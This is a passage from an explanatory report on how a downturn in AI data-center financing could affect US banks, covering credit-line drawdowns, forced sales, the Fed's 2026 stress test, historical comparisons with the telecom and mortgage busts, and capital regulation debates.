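AI companies now depend heavily on the bond market. The Fed counted $680 billion of new AI debt by October, or about $68 billion a month. If the market closed for three months and the companies kept building at the same speed, they would need about $200 billion from somewhere else. Borrowers in the industries that the Chicago Fed paper studied had about $300 billion of undrawn bank credit in late 2025, so covering the whole shortfall with bank credit would use up two-thirds of it. The draw could be smaller because the companies that need money only partly overlap with those that have the credit lines, and companies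 could also spend their cash or build more slowly.

The Chicago Fed paper warns that borrowers might draw on their credit lines shortly before they stop paying. On average, AI-adjacent companies had drawn business loans equal to 9 percent of a large bank's tier 1 capital, out of about 25 percent that the bank had promised them.

Suppose companies with a quarter of this credit default, and the bank loses 60 percent of what they owe. If they have drawn no more than the average, the bank loses:

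25% × 60% × $9 billion = $1.35 billion

If they draw everything before they default, it loses nearly three times as much:

25% × 60% × $25 billion = $3.75 billion

The researchers treat the full 25 percent of capital as the most a bank could lose on these loans. They consider a loss that large highly unlikely, because some borrowers would keep paying and the bank would recover part of its money from the rest.

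This danger depends on who draws the money. If Microsoft drew on a credit line, the bank would have another safe loan. Weak borrowers are more dangerous, but banks have some protection. Loan agreements usually let a bank refuse new money to a company that has already broken the terms, and a developer can normally draw on a construction loan only as work is completed. A weak company would therefore have to draw the money before its bank noticed the problem. The Chicago Fed paper gives no figures on how often borrowers manage this.

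### Forced sales

Investors who buy shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, even if they think the shares are cheap. Suppose a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund that often borrows heavily) buys $10 billion of AI shares with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans. Its lenders require the fund's own money to make up at least 20 percent of the shares' value.

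If the shares fall by 10 percent, from $10 billion to $9 billion, the fund's own stake falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. With that stake, it can own no more than $5 billion of shares, so the $1 billion loss forces it to sell $4 billion of them. Those sales may push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

Barr raised this danger in his speech, according to EconoTimes, and said banks should keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. 樊 writes that hedge funds' leverage is at its highest since the data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds account for much of it. The funds use the money for many kinds of trades, including government bonds, so their record leverage is weak evidence of how much they have borrowed to buy AI shares.

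The Bank of England analysis uses the collapse of Archegos Capital Management to show how a bank can lose money on shares it bought for a client. Archegos was a private investment firm that bet on technology and other companies through *total return swaps*. In these contracts, a bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss. Banks often buy the shares themselves to cover what they may owe. When prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not provide the extra cash its banks demanded, and the banks had to sell the shares at falling prices. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

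AI shares are now a much larger part of the market than the shares in that episode were. Thirty AI-related companies chosen by JPMorgan made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value in October 2025, up from 26 percent in late 2022. If those companies lost 30 percent of their value, the index would fall by about 13 percent even if all other shares in it held steady.

The Bank of England analysis includes a more remote possibility, a shock in commodity markets. In 2022, nickel traders faced sudden demands for cash, which threatened such large defaults that the London Metal Exchange suspended trading in the metal. Data centers need an estimated 20 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, so an 8-gigawatt complex like the one in Ohio would need 160,000 to 320,000 tonnes. That is only about 1 percent of annual world use, so AI companies would have to change their plans drastically to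 cause a similar crisis in copper.

Markets have already absorbed some large losses, including the $4.2 trillion fall in AI suppliers' shares, without a chain of bank failures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that forced or hurried selling had made some recent market moves larger. For example, hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields when they reduced their debts. But the disruption spread very little to other markets. A decline over several months also gives funds more time to sell than a sudden crash would.

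### Why hidden risks make a selloff worse

It is often hard to find out who would bear the loss if an AI project failed, which could make forced sales worse. Barr (2026) discussed this problem in *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his November 16 speech in Milan. According to Lichtenberg, Barr warned that this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts."

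If one of ten $10 billion funds has lost $3 billion on a data center, investors who know which one can leave it and stay in the other nine. Investors who don't know may take some money out of all ten to be safe. If they withdrew 10 percent from each, the funds would have to raise $10 billion because of a $3 billion loss. The nine healthy funds might have to sell good loans to find the cash, which would lower the price of similar loans held by others.

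The same uncertainty can affect borrowers. A bank that can't tell how much a developer depends on a struggling tenant may refuse to extend the developer's loan. The developer could then default even if it depends little on that tenant.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on November 10 that complex AI financing makes it harder to judge the risk that a trading partner won't pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The ECB attributes this difficulty partly to companies that own stakes in each other and have promised to buy from or finance each other.

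There is little sign so far that investors are selling everything connected with AI. Loans for Oracle's delayed New Mexico campus, for example, were priced lower than those for its Texas and Wisconsin campuses. In the wider bond market, the extra yield on investment-grade company debt had barely changed since the Fed's spring report, and that on riskier debt had risen only slightly, by Fan's account. Investors seem able to distinguish between borrowers they can study. Barr's warning applies more to private funds and special-purpose entities, which publish much less.

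He was also less worried about direct losses than about some of these indirect effects. According to EconoTimes, he said that the debt behind the boom was still limited and that the largest banks had strong capital. The hyperscalers' total spending and borrowing had not yet passed that of telecommunications companies in the investment boom that began in 1995.

Barr also warned that trading firms that rely on AI models might all sell at the same time, and that AI agents acting for bank customers could move deposits fast enough to speed up a bank run, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Either event could leave banks with less time to deal with a credit problem in data centers, though it wouldn't start one.

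### Less lending and less spending

A bank that loses money on AI loans may lend less to borrowers with no connection to AI, such as restaurant chains and home builders. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and it wants to keep its capital ratio at 12 percent. If it loses $600 million, its remaining $11.4 billion can support only $95 billion of risk-weighted assets. It then has to reduce those assets by $5 billion, more than eight times its loss.

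The bank could avoid cutting its lending by raising new capital, paying smaller dividends or accepting a lower capital ratio. Banks that start with more capital than they need may not have to cut lending. The Federal Reserve describes a similar effect in which rising interest rates can lower the value of lenders' assets and so reduce the supply of credit. That supports the general mechanism, but the Fed was not writing about losses on AI loans.

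Household spending could fall even if every bank kept lending. People tend to spend less when their wealth shrinks. A common rule of thumb is that they spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose. If AI-linked shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion, as in Hepp's severe downturn scenario, annual spending would drop by $300 billion to $420 billion, or about 1 percent of the US economy.

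The spending estimate is probably too high for the United States. Foreigners own some of the shares, and rich households, which own most of the rest, may barely change what they buy. But even half the estimate would exceed $140 billion, Hepp's highest figure for credit losses.

Companies would also invest less. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft cut capital spending by a quarter from its 2026 level, they would spend at least $180 billion less a year. The US economy would shrink by less than that, since many chips are imported. The Bank of England analysis notes that AI investment played an outsized part in US growth in the first half of 2025, but describes the recession after the internet boom as mild.

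These effects could do more harm to banks than the AI loans. If people lose their jobs, some will miss payments on mortgages and credit cards, and shops and offices will lose customers. Banks lend far more to these borrowers than to data centers. This could happen even if US banks had made no AI loans, so it is a reason to worry about banks in an AI bust, but not necessarily about their AI lending.

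Central banks normally cut interest rates in a downturn. That may be harder than usual because, according to the ECB, major central banks had been raising rates in 2026 to contain inflation. The Bank of England says rising public debt has left governments less able to help in a future crisis.

### Where the central banks differ

The central banks describe many of the same dangers but disagree about how serious each one is. In October 2025, Bank of England staff wrote that AI had until that year mainly affected share prices, so a fall in those prices would not necessarily damage the financial system severely. They expected the danger to grow if companies borrowed as much as forecasters predicted, but did not estimate the possible losses. By November 2026, the Bank of England thought it "increasingly likely" that trouble in one part of the financial system would spread to another.

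The ECB considers banks' own exposure to a fall in AI-related assets immaterial and sees more danger in nonbank lenders. Its assessment covers banks in the euro area, which helps explain why it seems at odds with the Chicago Fed's figure of 25 percent of tier 1 capital. That figure also includes loans that have little to do with AI, and according to the Chicago Fed paper, the amount borrowers have drawn is relatively low.

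The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the financial risks of AI investment go beyond a temporary mispricing of assets and may include lasting structural changes. Slow losses could cost banks as much as a crash. If demand for older data centers weakened gradually, lenders might take losses one at a time over many years, as leases ended and owners failed to refinance.

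## Could US banks absorb the losses, and what are supervisors doing?

If the largest US banks lost 10 percent of the nearly $1 trillion of AI exposure that the Fed counted in November, they would lose nearly $100 billion. Judging by the Fed's 2026 stress test, large banks would earn that much before loan losses in about four months, even in a severe recession. The test estimates how a hypothetical recession would affect each large bank's profits and capital.

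### Losses of $20 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) covers 32 banks. At the end of 2025, they had about $1.61 trillion of CET1 capital, or 12.8 percent of their $12.58 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Over the test's nine quarters, they earn $719 billion before losses, or about $320 billion a year, and lose $708 billion.

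| Loss rate on $1 trillion | Loss | Share of CET1 capital | CET1 ratio if no profit offsets the loss | Share of one year's earnings in the test | Share of all losses in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $20 billion | 1.2 percent | 12.6 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| 5 percent | $50 billion | 3.1 percent | 12.4 percent | 16 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | $100 billion | 6.2 percent | 12.0 percent | 31 percent | 14 percent |

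US banks of all sizes made about $268 billion in 2024, after taxes and ordinary loan losses, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A $100 billion loss would equal more than a third of that. Bank shareholders would have a terrible year, but most of the banks' capital would be untouched.

A 10 percent loss is a reasonable guess at a bad outcome. In the Fed's hypothetical recession, banks lose 9.0 percent of their business loans and 8.8 percent of their commercial real estate loans. Those rates apply to money already lent, but the $1 trillion also includes undrawn credit. If half of the $1 trillion stayed undrawn, a $100 billion loss would be 20 percent of the money lent.

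The banks would have to lose about $1.04 trillion, slightly more than their entire AI exposure, for their combined ratio to fall to the 4.5 percent minimum. But a bank would face limits on dividends and bonuses long before that, because regulators add buffers to the minimum and the limits apply once a bank falls below its own total requirement. At some of the largest banks, that requirement is more than 11 percent. A bank with a ratio of 13 percent and a requirement of 11.5 percent has 1.5 points to spare. A drop of 0.8 points, the average effect of a $100 billion loss, would use up more than half of that.

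Charles Schwab, which makes almost no business loans, raises the average with a capital ratio of 30.4 percent. Bank of America's ratio was 11.4 percent and Wells Fargo's was 10.6 percent. Banks can't share capital with each other, so Schwab's spare capital would not help if a few other banks held most of the bad loans.

### Why one loss rate misleads

Banks' loss rates would differ across the five groups of borrowers in the Fed's figure. The Fed has not published a breakdown by group, so the split below is invented. The loss rates are also invented.

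| Borrowers | Exposure | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies and utilities | $500 billion | 0.5 percent | $2.5 billion |
| Private credit funds | $250 billion | 2 percent | $5 billion |
| Developers and special-purpose entities | $250 billion | 17 percent | $42.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$1 trillion** | **5 percent** | **$50 billion** |

Banks would lose about 17 percent of their lending to developers and special-purpose entities if a third of those borrowers defaulted and repaid half of what they owed. In this example, these borrowers account for a quarter of the exposure but 85 percent of the loss. The total loss depends as much on the split between them and the big companies and utilities, which is unpublished, as on the loss rate. If developers and special-purpose entities owed only $100 billion and the big companies and utilities owed $650 billion, the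 total loss would drop to about $25 billion. If developers and special-purpose entities owed $400 billion, it would rise to about $75 billion.

The rate for private credit funds is low because the funds' own investors absorb losses before the banks do. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech published in May 2026 that losses at these lenders "would need to be abnormally high for banks to be at risk." That is true of an average fund in an average recession, but it is less convincing for a fund whose borrowers all depend on demand for AI, because that fund's losses could well be abnormally high.

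Banks had committed $2.6 trillion to nonbank lenders by the end of 2025, including undrawn credit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of that, or $650 billion, was for private equity and private credit funds, up 17 percent in a year. Most of the money has nothing to do with data centers, but the funds could use some of the undrawn credit to finance them.

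A loss rate on AI loans also leaves out the damage an AI bust could do to other borrowers. In the Fed's scenario, the banks lose $203 billion on credit cards alone, twice the largest AI loss in the first table. An AI bust that caused a recession could therefore cost banks several hundred billion dollars, even if they recovered nearly all the money they lent for data centers.

### How the stress test treats AI

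The Fed evaluates the biggest banks' AI exposure through its annual stress test, according to EconoTimes. The test's main variables don't include a separate AI shock. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* describes a scenario in which investors' appetite for risk falls abruptly, setting off a global recession. Unemployment rises to 10 percent, commercial property loses 39 percent of its value, and share prices fall 58 percent, more than the S&P 500 fell in either the dot-com bust or the 2007–2009 crisis.

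In the stress test, the banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent after a year, then recovers to 12.7 percent. All 32 banks stay above the minimum, with First Citizens the lowest at 6.7 percent. If AI loans caused another $100 billion of losses when the combined ratio was at its lowest, it would drop to about 10.4 percent. This estimate overstates the losses because it counts some of them twice, as the test already includes the banks' AI loans from 2025 and earlier.

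The 1.6-point fall is smaller than in other recent tests. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that banks had been earning more interest, so its models project that they will also earn more in a recession. That projection may be too high if the extra interest comes from loans to data centers that then default.

The test gives a good idea of whether banks could survive the recession that an AI bust might cause. It is less informative about the AI loans themselves, for three reasons.

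- The test starts from the banks' accounts at the end of 2025, so it leaves out all their lending in 2026. The Fed's $1 trillion figure is much more recent.
- If the Fed's models treat data centers like the warehouses that banks report alongside them, they will miss the danger that one tenant's failure could stop the rent at several campuses at once.
- The scenario assumes that the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds falls to 2.3 percent, which raises the value of bonds that banks own. An AI bust while interest rates were high would not bring them that gain.

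The trend since 2018 also looks reassuring. *US banks cluster at stronger DFAST capital lows*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that the median capital low point for the 16 banks tested every year since 2018 rose from 7.7 percent that year to 11.6 percent in 2026. This may be because banks have become safer or because the tests have become easier. The 2026 scenario had a milder recession than the 2025 one but larger falls in share and commercial property prices, so it was not simply easier.

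### The telecom bust and the mortgage crisis

Two earlier borrowing booms ended very differently for US banks. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and many defaulted between 2001 and 2003. WorldCom, the largest of them, went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, about two months after drawing $2.65 billion from its bank credit line. Lenders now worry that weak AI companies will also draw on their credit lines shortly before failing.

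In 2002, federal examiners doubted that borrowers would fully repay $157 billion of large loans shared among lenders, more than 8 percent of the total they reviewed. The borrowers were companies in many industries, and foreign banks and investment funds held some of the loans. US commercial banks still made a record profit of about $90 billion that year.

Home mortgages did far more damage between 2007 and 2009. The table uses rounded FDIC figures for insured banks, and its write-offs cover all types of loans.

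| | 2001 to 2003 | 2007 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans written off | About $125 billion | About $330 billion |
| Bank failures | 18 | 168 |
| Profits | A record in 2002 | Almost none in 2008 and 2009 combined |

Few of the early failures had much to do with telecom. The largest, Superior Bank in Illinois, failed in 2001 because of loans to home buyers and other consumers with poor credit. The later figures understate the mortgage crisis, since more than 300 other banks failed between 2010 and 2013. They also leave out investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, which were not insured banks, and the banks that survived only with government help. The US government spent about $650 billion to stabilize the banking system and later recovered most of it, according to Barr's June 2026 speech, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*.

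The size of the debt explains part of the difference. US households owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2007, while the Fed put public debt for AI computing at $1.1 trillion in October 2026. But mortgage losses did more harm than the much larger fall in share prices after the dot-com boom, mainly because of how lenders had financed themselves.

**Leverage.** At the end of 2007, Lehman had about $31 of assets for each dollar of its own capital, so a fall of just over 3 percent in the value of those assets could make it insolvent. The 32 banks in the 2026 test had about $13 of assets for each dollar of tier 1 capital. But hedge funds and large life insurers are more heavily indebted than usual, and banks lend to many of them.

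Much AI infrastructure debt lasts for years, which makes it closer to telecom debt than to Lehman's. Lehman funded much of its portfolio with loans it had to renew every day, and when lenders refused, it could not sell its assets fast enough. Telecom companies mostly issued long-term bonds, and bondholders could lose money but couldn't demand early repayment. Banks always depend on money that customers can withdraw, but 樊 reports that the Fed found pressure on their deposits to be far below its 2022 peak.

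Bond investors took many of the losses from the telecom bust. Before 2008, banks kept many of the mortgage securities that seemed safest and promised to support the funds that bought others, so they still carried risk they thought they had passed on. AI lending partly resembles both cases. Bond investors hold most of the debt, but banks finance a growing number of the funds that make riskier loans.

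On balance, the direct danger to banks looks more like the telecom bust than the mortgage crisis, especially since hyperscalers, unlike WorldCom, have large profits from other businesses. The danger would grow if private credit funds borrowed much more from banks, or if banks could not sell their construction loans.

### Losses that banks have not yet taken

In its November report, the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient. It had good reasons, including capital near historic highs and few late payments by borrowers. But banks also own many bonds and other fixed-rate assets worth less than they paid.

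If new bonds pay 5 percent, a $100 bond that pays 2 percent and has ten years left would sell for about $77. The bank takes the $23 loss only if it has to sell, for example because depositors take out their money. This is roughly what happened to Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

US banks had about $300 billion of these unrealized losses on securities at the end of 2025, three times the largest AI loss considered above. Some of the biggest banks already subtract part of their losses from their capital. Unrealized losses and similar items had lowered the 32 banks' capital by $76.6 billion at that date. At other banks, the capital ratio can look healthy even though a forced sale of bonds would quickly lower it.

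Falling interest rates would shrink these losses, and in the stress test the banks recover $42.6 billion this way. The test leaves out the dangerous case in which AI borrowers default while high inflation keeps interest rates up. According to 樊, Treasury yields rose considerably between the Fed's spring and autumn reports, and market contacts named higher long-term rates among their main worries.

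### How much capital is enough?

Fed governor Michael Barr agrees that the largest banks have strong capital now, but in the June speech he objected to the direction of policy. By his count, changes that regulators had made or proposed would lower the capital required of the eight largest banks by 6 percent, or $60 billion. That is more than the $50 billion these banks would lose at a 5 percent loss rate on the whole $1 trillion. His figures imply that their total capital requirement was about $1 trillion, so a $100 billion loss would equal a tenth of it.

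Barr said that banks pursuing profit may take excessive risks if rules are too weak, and that looser rules can give the economy a "sugar high" of extra lending, followed by a worse bust. He cited research finding that US states that deregulated less in the 1980s had smaller credit booms, but also smaller falls in employment in the recession that followed.

He also argued that setting capital requirements slightly too low is worse than setting them slightly too high, because the first can sharply raise the risk of a crisis, while the second slows economic growth a little. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that capital of 15 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed the losses in most past banking crises in rich countries. The 32 banks had CET1 capital of 12.8 percent, which is below that range, and total regulatory capital of 16.2 percent, which is near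 the bottom of it.

Bowman (2026) argued the opposite in *Supervision and regulation*, her testimony to Congress two days earlier. She said some requirements overlap with one another or are stricter than the actual risk justifies, and that they push lending toward nonbank companies with looser rules. Banks made about 60 percent of US mortgages in 2008 and only about 35 percent in 2023. She also said examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and procedures that posed no threat to a bank.

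Capital rules can greatly affect how much a bank can lend. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, $100 million of capital supports $1 billion of loans that count in full. If regulators let the bank count those loans at 65 percent, the same capital supports about $1.54 billion. The extra lending helps the bank compete with private credit funds, but it also increases the amount the bank could lose by about half.

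Bowman's argument partly holds for AI lending, because a data-center loan at a large bank appears in reports to the Fed, while the same loan at a private credit fund may not. But lower requirements might not bring many of these loans back to banks, because banks' own limits on exposure to tenants such as Oracle would still stop some of them. Barr responds that funds should face stricter rules, since banks lend to them and would share their losses.

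When capital requirements fall, banks can keep the extra capital as protection. After passing the 2026 stress test, the large banks instead paid shareholders more in dividends and share buybacks than the previous record, set in 2019, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Their combined capital ratio had already fallen from 13.2 percent to 12.8 percent during 2025, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. On their current assets, that difference is worth about $50 billion.

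### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the changes loosened the rules, and none of the main ones dealt specifically with AI lending.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Fed made it easier for the 36 largest institutions to earn a "well managed" rating |
| November 2025 | Regulators relaxed the leverage ratio, which limits a large bank's total assets regardless of their risk |
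| December 2025 | The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency withdrew 2013 guidance on loans to heavily indebted companies |
| February 2026 | The Fed froze the buffers it sets through the stress test until 2027 |
| March 2026 | Regulators proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes |
| April 2026 | Regulators lowered a simplified capital requirement for community banks to 8 percent |
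| September 2026 | The Fed changed how it runs the stress test and uses the results |

The 2013 guidance warned banks about lending to companies with debts of more than six times annual EBITDA. It mainly affected private equity buyouts, but its withdrawal may also give banks more freedom to lend to neoclouds. Because buffers were frozen, the 2026 stress test did not change how much capital any bank had to hold, even though its projected loan losses were larger.

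Supervision also became lighter. Examiners use *matters requiring attention* to tell a bank about a weakness it must fix. Barr said that the number of these at the largest banks had fallen by about half between 2024 and the end of 2025, while the share of large banks with a "well managed" rating had doubled. The Fed had also cut staff and carried out fewer reviews that compare several banks. Such a review would be one of the best ways to discover that multiple banks were relying on the same tenant.

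The Fed's board approved the September changes by six votes to one, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios every year, and on major changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two stress test results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

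Averaging makes the buffer respond more slowly to a lending boom. Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has been losing 3 percentage points of capital in each test. It then lends heavily to data centers and loses 5 points in the next test. Under the old method, its buffer would rise by 2 points, or $20 billion. With averaging, it would need only $10 billion more at first, and the rest a year later if the next result were just as bad. A bank that cuts its risks would also have to wait for the full reduction in its buffer.

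Banks had campaigned for more openness, and their trade groups sued the Fed over the test in December 2024. They say public comment makes the test more accurate and lets them plan their capital sensibly. Openness could also help outsiders notice if the models treat a data center like a warehouse. But banks would see the same gap and could use it to make risky loans that the test treats as safe. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

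The September rules also made one part of the test tougher. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. That could be useful if one of the shocks were a collapse in AI shares and bonds.

### Kevin Warsh's AI scenarios

Fed staff have begun to study AI separately. Fed chair Kevin Warsh told a conference on productivity and jobs on November 16 that staff were modeling scenarios ranging from an economic boom to an AI disappointment, according to Lichtenberg. The Fed has not said that the scenarios will affect banks' capital requirements.

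Their value for bank supervision will depend on the details. A scenario in which AI shares fall and unemployment rises would add little to the existing test. Supervisors would learn more from one in which a large tenant stopped paying rent, bond investors refused to refinance finished data centers, and neoclouds drew down all their bank credit lines, even if the rest of the economy was healthy. To run that scenario, the Fed would need to know which tenant each loan depends on.

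### Would better reporting help?

One proposal would require companies to report how much computing their GPUs deliver. Lenders now have to guess how long chips will earn money. Regular figures on the hours operators sold, the prices they charged and the age of their chips would show whether customers were still renting older GPUs. If a neocloud's chips were busy 90 percent of the time at $2 an hour, and a year later 60 percent of the time at $1 an hour, each chip would bring in a third as much revenue. With these figures, a bank could see its collateral losing value months before the neocloud missed a payment.

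Such figures would be hard to interpret for the largest companies. Meta uses most of its computing for its own products, so nobody pays a market price for it. A busy chip may also be doing work of little value, and companies could keep chips busy to improve their figures. Operators would object to revealing their spare capacity to competitors, but regulators could publish only industry totals. The reports would probably be most useful for neoclouds, which sell computing time and borrow directly against their chips.

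GPU reports also wouldn't show which banks would lose money. The Fed could get a better idea of that, and more simply, by asking large banks on the form where they report business loans whether a loan finances a data center, who the main tenant is and who has guaranteed the debt. The banks should know the answers for direct loans, so the cost would be modest. Loans to private credit funds would still be hard to trace.

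Another proposal would limit how much AI debt pension funds can hold, to protect retirees from fund managers who bet too heavily on data centers. A fund with 20 percent of its assets in AI debt would lose 6 percent of its assets if that debt lost 30 percent of its value. With a 5 percent limit, it would lose 1.5 percent.

But a limit on debt would not reduce most pension funds' larger exposure to AI companies, which comes from owning their shares. AI-related companies made up 44 percent of the S&P 500 in late 2025, so a pension fund with half its money in an index fund that tracks the S&P 500 would have had about 22 percent of its assets in those companies.

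A limit could also leave banks with more risk. Pension funds, like insurers, are well suited to hold long-term debt, and if they bought less of it, banks might have to keep their construction loans for longer. A cap on debt that depends on any single tenant would do less harm than a cap on all AI debt, since funds could still buy the bonds but would have to spread their money among several tenants. A single-tenant cap would require the same information about tenants and guarantees that bank supervisors need.
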